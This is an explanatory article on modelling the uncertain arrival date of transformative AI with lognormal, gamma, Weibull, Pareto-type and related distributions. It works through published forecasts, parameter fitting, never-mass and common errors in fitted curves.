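# Modelling uncertainty about the arrival date of transformative AI with lognormal and other heavy-tailed distributions

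## What a forecast of AI's arrival date contains

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence on the world. The evidence is too thin to fix a single date, so many forecasters give a probability distribution, which spreads a total of 100% over the dates they think possible. The published distributions tend to rise quickly to a peak a few years ahead and then fall slowly over several decades. One of the simplest standard curves with this shape is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Fitting such a curve to a forecaster's views requires defining first the event being forecast and then some terms.

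### Choosing the milestone

The broadest milestone in common use is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. That definition is broad, so each forecaster has to narrow it. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord counts AI as transformative once it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). He gives this an even chance of happening by 2038.

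The term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) comes from surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so a machine that could do a surgeon's work for less money would count before any hospital bought one. The combined answers of 1,714 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The survey also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecasts for FAOL were decades later.

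Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone while most of the economy was largely unchanged, so it comes before transformative AI. In August 2026 their median dates for it were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). The AI Futures Project, which publishes their forecasts, describes the "superhuman coder" used in their earlier model as a similar but somewhat stronger standard.

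Forecasters can use the same label for different events. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "HLMI" from a survey of forecasters, seventeen years earlier than the researchers' median of 2047. But there the term means AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no condition on cost and no requirement to do physical work. The survey was also conducted later and had different respondents. The two medians therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from disagreement about the speed of progress.

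Ord concedes that such thresholds are vague and that people may argue afterwards about the year in which AI crossed one. He compares artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broadly human-level ability, to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly when planning their route from below but struggle to locate once they are in the mist. A year or two of ambiguity matters little in a forecast that spans decades, but it matters more for the earliest arrival dates, when a year or two can be most of the remaining wait.

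### Reading one forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo has published unusually detailed forecasts, including one for when AI will be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The AI Futures Project calls this milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. In the version that Ord reproduces in the Forethought essay, the most likely year is 2028, the chance of arrival by then is 27%, and the chance reaches 50% in 2030. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance that TED-AI arrives within about one year and a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away, arriving after 2050.

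The forecast concerns the arrival time, T, the number of years from a stated starting date (here early 2026) until the milestone. Ord also adds up the probability within each US presidential term, which gives enough points to sketch the whole curve.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | about 10 points |
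| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | about 9 points |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | about 3 points |
| January 2037 to about 2051 | 14% | 90% | about 1 point |
| After about 2051 | 10% | | |

The third column gives values of the cumulative distribution function (CDF), the probability that transformative AI has arrived by each date. The CDF never decreases over time. The last column approximates the density, the curve for which the area underneath between two dates is the probability of arrival between them.

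The mode is the date at which the density peaks. 2028 is the most likely single year but is still unlikely, since 73% of the probability lies later. The next presidential term holds more probability than the current one, which contains the mode. Its average probability per year is lower, but it has four full years, while the current term had fewer than three left. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also wrote about their modal year, and their medians were somewhat later.

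Each percentile of a forecast is the date by which the forecast gives that percentage chance of arrival. The 50th percentile is the median, which for Kokotajlo falls about four years from the start. The range from the 10th percentile to the 90th is the 80% interval, which leaves a 20% chance that the arrival date falls outside it. Kokotajlo's interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

The mean is the average arrival time, with each date weighted by its probability. Unlike the median, it depends on how late the latest dates are. If arrivals in each of the first four blocks in the table came at the middle of the block's period, those blocks would together contribute between five and six years to the mean. If arrivals in the final 10% came 40 years out on average, they would add another four years (10% of 40), for a mean of about 10 years. If they came 100 years out, the mean would be about 16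 years, while the median would still be four.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since moved their dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In the earlier version that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's figure was somewhere between 10% and 27%. That older forecast is out of date, but it is still useful as an exercise in reading forecasts.

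### Why the late side is longer

Kokotajlo's median is about three years after his 10th percentile and 21 years before his 90th. His distribution is therefore right-skewed, meaning that it stretches further on the late side, and there are reasons to expect that shape here.

One source of skew is the starting date, because arrival cannot lie in the past. If the median is four years away, AI can arrive at most four years earlier than the median, but there is no limit to how much later it can arrive. This bound causes skew when the uncertainty is as large as the wait, as it is in most AI forecasts. Someone who expected arrival in 30 years, give or take three, could reasonably hold a symmetrical forecast because that range is far from the starting date.

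The other reason is that forecasters tend to be uncertain about the pace of progress by a multiple, and less by a fixed number of years. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues add that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is nearly symmetric in ratios, since 3 is 1.5 times 2 and 2 is about 1.5 times 1.3. Suppose the remaining work would take ten years at the historical rate. It would take five years at the central estimate, 3.3 at the fast one and 7.7 at the slow one. The fast case is 1.7 years shorter than the central one and the slow case is 2.7 years longer, although the uncertainty about pace was almost balanced. Wider uncertainty increases the imbalance. At four times the central pace the work would take 1.25 years, and at a quarter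 of the central pace it would take 20.

Kokotajlo used this kind of arithmetic in August 2026 when he compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In the AI Futures Project update, he estimated that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the world runs at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 if it runs at 60%.

His TED-AI forecast also looks much closer to symmetrical about the median when measured in factors rather than years. In round figures, the 10th percentile is the median divided by four, and the 90th is the median multiplied by about six. A lognormal is exactly symmetrical in factors, which is much of its appeal for this problem. Because the two factors here differ, a lognormal would fit these three points closely but not exactly.

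### Skew and heavy tails

Skew describes how the two sides of a distribution differ. Whether the tail is heavy depends only on how quickly the probability of very late dates falls, so a distribution can be skewed without having a heavy tail, or the reverse.

A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than that of any exponential distribution. An exponential distribution describes a wait that has the same chance of ending in every year that it lasts. If its median is four years, a quarter of the probability remains after eight years and an eighth after twelve. This distribution is strongly right-skewed, with its mode at zero and its mean at 5.8 years, but only 1.3% of the probability remains after 25 years. Formally, if T is the number of years until arrival and P(T > t) is the probability that arrival takes longer than t years, the tail is heavy when e^(λt) × P(T > t) has no upper limit as t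 grows, for every positive number λ. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) has an equivalent test, that the mean of e^(λT) is infinite for every positive λ.

*Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) lists the exponential and gamma distributions as light-tailed, although both are right-skewed. Its heavy-tailed examples include Student's t, although the standard form is symmetrical (and unsuitable for arrival times, because it allows negative values). Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers before averaging. Their HLMI forecast stretches over many decades, but its tail is light because they chose the gamma. Three answers from each respondent could not have shown whether the tail should be light or heavy.

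The same caution applies to Kokotajlo's 10% probability beyond 25 years. That is far more than the exponential's 1.3%, but some other light-tailed curve could pass through the same point. A tail is heavy or light because of how it declines at arbitrarily distant dates, and beyond the last percentile a forecaster states, that decline depends only on the fitted curve.

The lognormal is heavy-tailed by this definition, but all its moments are finite, including the mean. The r-th moment is the mean of T^r. The Pareto distribution, a standard power law, can have an infinite mean. Its probability of arrival after time t falls roughly in proportion to 1/t^α when t is large. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, shows that only the moments below α are finite, so the mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

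The last 10% of Kokotajlo's forecast can show how that happens. Suppose α is 1, so that each doubling of the wait halves the remaining probability: 10% beyond 25 years, 5% beyond 50, 2.5% beyond 100. The 5% between 25 and 50 years adds at least 1.25 years to the mean (5% of 25). The 2.5% between 50 and 100 years adds at least another 1.25, as does every later doubling, so the mean is infinite even though the median is still four years.

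Authors define "heavy-tailed" differently. *Loss Data Analytics* reserves the term for distributions with an infinite moment, which would make the lognormal light-tailed. The broader definition covers any distribution whose tail decays more slowly than an exponential, and *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) explicitly includes the lognormal.

### Never-mass and the conditions on a forecast

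These standard curves all place 100% of the probability on finite dates. A forecaster may also think that the milestone might never arrive, perhaps because of an unrelated catastrophe or a permanent ban. The probability of that outcome is called never-mass. With 10% never-mass, the CDF levels off at 90%. The median still exists as long as never-mass is below 50%. However, any amount of never-mass makes the mean infinite or undefined, as the April 2026 LessWrong post *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* points out. A forecaster can still give a conditional mean, which averages only over the cases in which the milestone arrives.

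A median can also be conditional on the event happening by some date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's answers to questions about AGI, given in April and May 2026. The threshold was a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Conditional on that agreement, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median falls after 2050. The other 20% includes arrival after 2100, so it is not all never-mass.

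Other conditions concern pauses, wars and regulation. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to forecast HLMI assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. It acknowledged that its earlier documents had implied that its forecasters allowed for slowdowns, when some of them were in practice assuming none. Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay predates that clarification.

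The median can differ by years between the two readings. Suppose his figures assume no slowdown, and a reader assigns a 20% chance to a slowdown long enough to push arrival past January 2033. The reader's overall chance of arrival by that month is 0.8 × 63%, or about 50%, and the median moves from 2030 to the start of 2033.

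## Building a lognormal forecast and seeing what its parameters imply

A lognormal has two parameters, so two percentiles determine the whole curve. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance by one date and a 90% chance by another, every other probability can be calculated from a formula. Some of these will be for dates the forecaster never considered, so it is useful to calculate several of them before adopting the curve.

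### From two percentiles to a curve

The fitting takes four steps:

1. Choose a starting date, normally the day of the forecast.
2. State the 10th and 90th percentiles as numbers of years from that date, q10 and q90.
3. Take the natural logarithm of each.
4. Solve for μ, the mean of the logarithm of T, and σ, its standard deviation.

The last step works because a normal distribution's 10th percentile lies 1.2816 standard deviations below its mean and its 90th percentile lies the same distance above it. So ln q10 = μ − 1.2816σ and ln q90 = μ + 1.2816σ. Adding the equations gives μ, and subtracting them gives σ.

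In January 2027, a hypothetical forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within 2 years and a 90% chance of arriving within 32. The natural logarithms of 2 and 32 are 0.693 and 3.466. Their average, 2.079, is μ, and their difference is 2.773.

| Quantity | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | e^μ = √(q10 × q90) | √(2 × 32) | 8 years (January 2035) |
| σ | ln(q90/q10) / 2.563 | 2.773 / 2.563 | 1.08 |
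| Mode | e^(μ−σ²) | 8 × e^(−1.170) | 2.5 years (mid-2029) |
| Mean | e^(μ+σ²/2) | 8 × e^(0.585) | 14.4 years (2041) |
| CDF, the chance of arrival within t years | Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | Φ((1.609 − 2.079)/1.082), for t = 5 | 33% |

Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. In Excel or Google Sheets, LOGNORM.DIST(5, 2.079, 1.082, TRUE) returns the 33% directly.

The median is the geometric mean of the two percentiles (the square root of their product), which is well below their midpoint of 17. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this rule in *Timelines Forecast* to turn their own 80% intervals into lognormal inputs for a simulation.

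The mode comes more than five years before the median because equal steps on a logarithmic scale cover unequal numbers of years. The doubling from 2 to 4 years has a 16% probability, or about 8 percentage points a year. The doubling from 8 to 16 years has a higher total probability, 24%, but spread over eight years that is only about 3 points a year. The chance of arrival by the mode is always Φ(−σ), which is 14% here. The chance of arrival by the mean, 14.4 years, is Φ(σ/2), or 71%, so a plan that needed that long would probably run out of time.

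Any two percentiles determine the parameters. *How to determine distribution parameters from quantiles* (Grilo, 2022) gives the general method, which is to solve the normal distribution's equations using the logarithms of the two values. With quartiles, the divisor is 1.349 instead of 2.563. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of arrival within 4 years and a 75% chance within 16 again has a median of 8 years, with σ = 1.386/1.349 = 1.03.

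Some people are surer of the most likely year than of an early percentile. They can fit the lognormal from its mode m and 90th percentile q90, using σ = √(0.411 + ln(q90/m)) − 0.641 and μ = ln m + σ². A mode of 2.5 years and a 90th percentile of 32 years give the same σ of 1.08 and median of 8 years.

Engineers also use the lognormal to model component lifetimes. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards agency, specifies the distribution by its median and σ, which are easier to interpret than μ and σ. It includes a worked example that can be used to check a spreadsheet. With σ at 0.5 and a median life of 20,000 hours, the chance of failure by 5,000 hours is 0.2781%. For a given σ, this probability depends only on the ratio of the two times, so the chance of arrival within 2 years is also 0.28% when the median is 8 years.

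### What σ does to the near and far dates

Two forecasters can agree on a median of 8 years and disagree about almost everything else. Each row below keeps the median at 8.

| σ | 80% interval (years) | Mode (years) | Mean (years) | Chance within 3 years | Chance beyond 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 to 15.2 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 3.1 to 20.9 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 9.5% | 3.9% |
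| 1.0 | 2.2 to 28.8 | 2.9 | 13.2 | 16% | 9.3% |
| 1.25 | 1.6 to 39.7 | 1.7 | 17.5 | 22% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 to 54.7 | 0.8 | 24.6 | 26% | 19% |

σ is easiest to interpret when converted to the factor e^(1.2816σ). The 80% interval runs from the median divided by this factor to the median multiplied by it. The factor is 1.9 when σ is 0.5, 3.6 when σ is 1 and 6.8 when σ is 1.5.

Going from the top row to the bottom makes arrival within three years about ten times as likely and a wait of more than 30 years about 46 times as likely. Someone who becomes less sure of a forecast but keeps the same median therefore gives a higher probability to arrival in the next three years, even if they didn't mean to. The mode also moves from just over six years away to ten months away, so a forecaster's "most likely year" can change because their confidence changed, even if their median didn't.

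The mean rises from 9 years to almost 25 as the late tail grows. If we instead hold the mean fixed, the median falls as σ grows, because it equals the mean times e^(−σ²/2). These rows keep the mean at 14.4 years.

| σ | Median (years) | Mode (years) | Chance within 3 years | Chance beyond 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.7 | 9.9 | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| 1.0 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 14% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 38% | 11% |

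Extra uncertainty now makes the median eight years earlier. The chance of waiting more than 30 years hardly changes between the last two rows, but the chance of waiting more than a century rises from 0.7% to 2.1%. These very long waits keep the average from falling, even though most of the probability shifts to earlier dates.

Some software asks for a lognormal's mean and standard deviation. A user who raises the standard deviation just to be more cautious, and keeps the mean fixed, also shortens the median wait. It is safer to keep the median fixed, because forecasters rarely have a firm opinion about the mean of a skewed distribution, but most can say when they think the probability passes 50%.

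### The starting date and minimum delays

Forecasters think in calendar dates, but the formula uses the number of years from a starting date, so the choice of that date affects the answer. In the worked example, the two percentiles are January 2029 and January 2059. Below, the forecaster keeps those dates and moves the starting date one year earlier and one year later.

| Start | q10 and q90 (years) | σ | Mode | Median | Chance by January 2032 |
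|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3 and 33 | 0.94 | February 2030 | December 2035 | 29% |
| January 2027 | 2 and 32 | 1.08 | June 2029 | January 2035 | 33% |
| January 2028 | 1 and 31 | 1.34 | December 2028 | July 2033 | 40% |

The median moves by more than two years between the top and bottom rows, though the forecaster's stated beliefs are the same in every row. A later start leaves fewer years until the early percentile, so the ratio between the percentiles grows from 11 to 31, and σ grows with it. The fit is especially sensitive to the start date when the early percentile is only a year or two away. Shifting the start by a year would make little difference to a forecast with percentiles of 20 and 60 years.

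In the forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025, Lifland gave a lognormal for the date when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, with an 80% interval from 1 September 2025 to 1 January 2031. The median also depends on the date from which time is counted. Counting from 1 April 2025 puts it in October 2026, and counting from 1 January 2025 puts it at the very end of December 2026. Entering the calendar years themselves (2025.67 and 2031) into the formula would in effect count from the year 0. The median would then fall around May 2028, midway through the interval, and the distribution would have almost no skew.

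The natural start date for the distribution is the day of the forecast, since arrival is possible from then on. An earlier start date puts some probability on dates that have already passed. That probability is only 0.7% in the table's top row, but it grows quickly if the start date is several years before the forecast.

A forecaster may think that arrival is impossible for a while after the forecast date, perhaps because no company could train and test the necessary system in under a year. The shifted lognormal adds a third parameter for this, a minimum delay d, and replaces t with t − d in every formula. NIST calls d a waiting time and advises subtracting it from all the data before fitting the usual two-parameter curve.

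A forecaster can add the delay in two ways, which have opposite effects. One is to keep the curve's shape and shift it later. A one-year delay then moves the worked case's median from 8 years to 9 and its 10th and 90th percentiles to 3 and 33 years. The chance of arrival within 5 years falls from 33% to 26%.

The forecaster can instead keep the stated percentiles and refit. Subtracting one year from 2 and 32 leaves 1 and 31, as in the bottom row of the last table. The median falls to 6.6 years and the chance within 5 years rises to 40%. Ruling out the first year makes the next few more likely because the forecaster still gives a 10% chance by the end of year two, and all of that 10% must now fall in the second year. The choice between the two versions depends on whether the 10% already took the delay into account.

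### Adding a chance that AI never arrives

A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives can multiply the lognormal's CDF by 0.9, which makes the chance of arrival within t years 0.9 × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ).

If the forecaster's percentiles assumed that transformative AI does arrive eventually, μ and σ stay the same. In the worked case, including a 10% chance that it never arrives lowers the chance of arrival within 5 years from 33% to 30%. The overall median moves from 8 years to 9.3, because 50% overall is 55.6% of the cases in which it arrives. The chance that it has not arrived after 30 years rises from 11% to 20%, and half of that 20% is the chance that it never arrives.

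If the forecaster's probabilities already account for a 10% chance that AI never arrives, the forecaster has to divide them by 0.9 before fitting the lognormal. Suppose they gave a 10% chance of arrival within 2 years and a 50% chance within 8. Given that AI does arrive, those chances become 11.1% and 55.6%, which correspond to z-scores of −1.221 and 0.140. So σ = ln 4 / 1.361 = 1.02, and the median arrival time, given that AI arrives, is 6.9 years. The overall chance of arrival within 5 years is then 34%, about the same as if the forecaster had assumed AI was certain to arrive eventually.

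The same step exposes a contradiction in the original numbers. If a forecaster gives a 90% overall chance of arrival within 32 years and a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives, no probability is left for arrival after 32 years. People who give a 90th percentile often haven't considered the chance that it never arrives, and it's worth estimating that chance before fitting a distribution.

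### When the shape is justified

The product of many independent positive factors is approximately lognormal when no single factor dominates. This is because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms, none of them dominant, tends towards a normal distribution.

An arrival time could plausibly have this form. In a toy model, the wait equals the amount of research still required, divided by the product of the number of researchers, the computing power per researcher and the efficiency with which they use it. Suppose each of these four factors has a lognormal 80% range from half the central estimate to double it, which corresponds to a σ of 0.54. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, so the σ of the wait is 0.54 × √4, or 1.08. With a median of 8 years, the 80% interval is 2 to 32 years, the same as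 in the worked case.

The width of that interval depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If all four factors were wrong in the same direction, their ranges would multiply in full and the interval would run from six months to 128 years. An investment boom could raise both hiring and the supply of chips, so at least some of the errors in a real forecast are probably correlated. A forecaster who builds σ up from separate ranges and ignores the correlation will get a distribution that is too narrow.

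Reliability engineers have a related argument. NIST describes a component in which each small random shock increases the damage in proportion to the damage already there. The logarithm of the damage is then a sum of small shocks, so the damage at any date is roughly lognormal. NIST infers that the time when damage reaches a breaking point will be roughly lognormal too. If AI capability also grows by random percentages, the same reasoning would give a lognormal distribution for the date when it crosses a threshold.

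The final inference is only approximate, however, because a lognormal level on each date does not strictly imply a lognormal crossing time. If the logarithm of the level drifts steadily upwards with random shocks, the crossing time exactly follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. NIST also limits the argument to one failure mode at a time. Transformative AI might come from scaling up present methods or might require a new idea, and a forecast that combines the two routes need not be lognormal even if the forecast for each route is.

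Forecasters often use the lognormal because it is a convenient way to draw a smooth curve through the two or three percentiles they have stated. This is reasonable, but the fit is no evidence that the lognormal is the right shape. NIST warns that the lognormal and the Weibull often fit a small sample equally well, yet give failure rates that differ by orders of magnitude far outside the data. A component manufacturer can eventually collect more failure data, but forecasters have no sample of past arrivals of transformative AI.

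A commenter on the LessWrong question *What's a good probability distribution family* calls the lognormal "a good first guess" for AGI timelines but says its tails are too small at both ends. They guess that a forecast derived from causes such as hardware and economics would beat a simple curve by only one or two bits of logarithmic score, which means putting two to four times as much probability on the date that turned out to be right. This is one person's guess, but it suggests that the choice of curve is a modest problem near the middle of the distribution.

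A lognormal can be seriously inaccurate far from the middle of the distribution. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI research that speeds up further AI research, where growth explodes only if an uncertain exponent exceeds a critical value. The wait is inversely proportional to the margin above that value. If the margin could be arbitrarily small, the wait could be arbitrarily long. The chance of waiting longer than t then falls only in proportion to 1/t, so the expected wait is infinite.

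In the paper's illustration, which it does not offer as a forecast, the median wait is 17.3 months if the exponent is above the critical value, with a 15% chance of more than 5 years and a 7.4% chance of more than 10. A lognormal with the same median and the same chance of more than 5 years has a σ of 1.2. It gives a 5.3% chance of more than 10 years, which is fairly close to the model's figure, but only a 0.02% chance of more than 100 years. The model gives about 0.7%, some 35 times as much.

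### Errors to look for in a fitted curve

A forecaster who sets a wide interval can unintentionally create a spike in probability density in the first months. The chance of arrival by the mode, where the density peaks, is Φ(−σ), which drops below 10% once σ exceeds 1.28. The peak therefore comes before the 10th percentile whenever the 90th percentile is more than about 27 times the 10th. For example, if the 10th and 90th percentiles are 1 and 50 years, the density peaks at about eight months.

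Kokotajlo's older forecast for TED-AI comes close to this limit. His 10th and 90th percentiles were roughly 1 and 25 years from early 2026. A lognormal through them peaks in early 2027, about a year before his stated mode of 2028. It gives a 33% chance of arrival by January 2029 (he gave 28%) and a 60% chance by January 2033 (he gave 63%). These differences are small enough for most purposes, but quoting the fitted curve's peak as his "most likely year" would misstate his forecast.

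The median needs the same check, because the geometric-mean rule gives one whether or not the forecaster agrees with it. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for simulation modellers, recommends a lognormal when the reported central value is close to the geometric mean of the interval's ends. Ord's own forecast fails this test. His Forethought essay gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and a median of 2038, which was then about 12 years away. The geometric mean of 3 and 100 is 17.3 years, which would put the median in 2043.

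No two-parameter lognormal matches all three of Ord's numbers, so a modeller has to choose which to give up. He also mentions a chance of about 1 in 5 within five years, which helps compare the options.

| Lognormal that passes through | 10th percentile (years) | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 3 | 17.3 | 100 | 18% |
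| 10th percentile and median | 3 | 12 | 48 | 21% |
| Median and 90th percentile | 1.4 | 12 | 100 | 30% |
| Ord's stated figures | 3 | 12 | 100 | about 20% |

The lognormal fitted to his 10th percentile and median is the best of these for questions about the next decade, where its thin late tail does little harm, but a poor choice for questions about the second half of the century.

Adding a minimum delay lets the lognormal match all three percentiles exactly. The required delay is (q10 × q90 − q50²) / (q10 + q90 − 2 × q50), where q50 is the median. For Ord's percentiles this is 156/79, or just under 2 years. The resulting curve gives no chance of arrival before early 2028, peaks five months later, and raises the chance of arrival within 5 years to 25%. The exact match therefore requires a strange gap and spike that nothing in Ord's essay supports.

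Readers can also misread a sound lognormal forecast. Someone who hears "2 to 32 years" may picture a symmetrical range centred on 17. If they imagine a bell curve with those 10th and 90th percentiles, they will put 7% of the probability in the past and give a 22% chance of arrival within 8 years, when the forecaster meant 50%.

Experiments suggest that this is a common way to read a range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study in which Dieckmann and colleagues showed people numerical ranges with no information about the distribution. Most respondents assumed either that every value was equally likely or that central values were likelier, in roughly equal numbers. If every value were equally likely, the chance of arrival within 8 years would be 26%, again about half the true figure. The review *Communicating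 uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* adds that giving a best estimate led more people to picture a normal distribution. Adding a median may therefore not prevent the misreading, and a forecaster would do better to also give the probability of arrival by each of a few dates.

Software can introduce a similar mistake. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, typing "2 to 32" creates a lognormal with 2 and 32 as its 5th and 95th percentiles. If the forecaster meant them as the 10th and 90th, the median is still 8 years, so the output looks right. But σ is 0.84 instead of 1.08, and the chance of waiting more than 30 years is 6% instead of 11%.

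## Other distributions and the process each assumes

The lognormal is one of many distributions that rise to an early peak and then fall slowly. Most of the alternatives describe a simple process, such as waiting for a discovery or for the last of several tasks to finish, so a forecaster can choose among them partly by asking which process most resembles the route to transformative AI. To compare them on equal terms, this section uses the same forecast for each, with a 10% chance of arrival within 2 years and a 50% chance within 8, and leaves the 90th percentile open.

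Several of these processes are easiest to describe by their hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that transformative AI arrives in the next short period, given that it has not arrived yet.

### Waiting for breakthroughs

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, r, so P(T > t) = e^(−rt). It would suit a milestone that depended on a single lucky discovery, equally likely in any year if it had not already happened. Because the distribution has only one parameter, it cannot match both of the forecaster's percentiles. A median of 8 years requires a hazard of 8.7% a year, which puts the 10th percentile at 1.2 years.

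If AI needs n breakthroughs one after another, each with the same constant hazard r, the total wait t follows an Erlang distribution. Its density is r^n × t^(n−1) × e^(−rt) / (n−1)!. All the rows below have a median of 8 years.

| Breakthroughs needed | 10th percentile (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Chance within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 26.6 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 18.5 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 13.7 | 0.7% |

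If transformative AI requires more breakthroughs, very early arrival is less likely, because all of them would have to come quickly. The late tail is also thinner, since a long wait for one breakthrough tends to be offset by shorter waits for others.

The gamma distribution has the same formula but lets n be any positive number, with the gamma function Γ(n) in place of (n−1)!. Fitting the forecaster's two percentiles gives n = 1.52 and r = 0.15 a year. Because n is not a whole number, this forecast cannot come from a process that needs a fixed number of equal breakthroughs at a known rate. Analysts often use the gamma only as a convenient curve, as Grace and colleagues did for their survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* replaces it with interpolated curves that match each respondent's answers exactly.

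The Weibull distribution has P(T > t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), and its hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). It can arise when many independent groups or methods are racing and only the first success counts, just as a chain breaks at its weakest link. Fitting it to the forecaster's percentiles gives k = 1.36 and λ = 10.5 years. The hazard then rises from 7% a year after two years to 12% after eight and 19% after thirty, so a very long wait is almost impossible.

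A commenter in the LessWrong thread *What's a good probability distribution family to use for AGI timelines?* argues that the probability should rise even faster, with the chance of AGI growing exponentially with the supply of computing power. They suggest, for example, 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. An exponentially growing hazard produces a Gompertz distribution, P(T > t) = exp(−(a/b)(e^(bt) − 1)). For the forecaster with percentiles at 2 and 8 years, the hazard would double every 4.7 years and the 90th percentile would be 14.5 years. Someone replied that we know too little about AGI to justify 99% by 2040, because anyone using such a model should be very unsure of the growth rate and average over many possible values.

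### When the rate is unknown

Averaging over an unknown hazard rate makes the late tail heavier. Suppose the hazard is constant, but a forecaster doesn't know whether it is 20% or 1% a year. If it is 20%, transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years, so very long waits come almost entirely from the 1% case.

If the forecaster's uncertainty about r follows a gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter λ, averaging e^(−rt) over it gives P(T > t) = (1 + t/λ)^(−α). This is the Lomax distribution, a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero. For large t, P(T > t) falls in proportion to 1/t^α. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* uses a related approach with discrete trials instead of continuous time.

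The Lomax density is highest at time zero, and its median is always more than about 6.6 times its 10th percentile, so it cannot fit a forecast with a 10th percentile of 2 years and a median of 8 years. The ordinary Pareto, P(T > t) = (m/t)^α for t above a minimum m, can fit this forecast, but the result is hard to believe because it allows no arrival in the first 1.56 years and puts the 90th percentile at 356 years.

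The log-logistic distribution comes from averaging a Weibull in the same way. If an unknown, exponentially distributed factor multiplies the Weibull's hazard, averaging over that factor gives P(T > t) = 1/(1 + (t/m)^β), where m is the median. The odds that AI has arrived by time t are then (t/m)^β. For the forecaster, β is 1.585, so the odds triple whenever the time doubles. They are 1 to 9 at 2 years, 1 to 3 at 4 years, even at 8, 3 to 1 at 16 and 9 to 1 at 32. A forecaster can check these odds against their own beliefs without software.

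Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, combines an unknown rate with several breakthroughs. The paper is an economic model of how households would save if they expected AI to replace all human labor and raise productivity growth to 30% a year. In it, AI arrives after n breakthroughs, and each month brings a chance p of achieving the next one. Maresca draws p from a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1, so the number of months required follows a negative beta-binomial distribution:

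P(N = m) = C(m−1, n−1) × B(a+n, b+m−n) / B(a, b)

N is the month of the final breakthrough, C(m−1, n−1) counts the ways to place the earlier ones, B is the beta function, and a and b set the spread of p. Maresca describes the breakthroughs as differing in difficulty, but the standard formula applies one value of p to all of them, so it mainly reflects uncertainty about how hard the whole problem is.

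Uncertainty about p, the monthly chance of a breakthrough, can matter more than the number of breakthroughs needed. If three breakthroughs are needed and p is exactly 1/32, the mean wait is 8 years, with a 3.8% chance of finishing within 2 years and a 0.003% chance of taking more than 40. If p instead follows a beta distribution with a = 2 and b = 62, its average is still 1/32, but the mean wait almost doubles to 15.75 years. The chance of finishing within 2 years rises to 6.2%, and the chance of taking more than 40 years rises to 6.8%.

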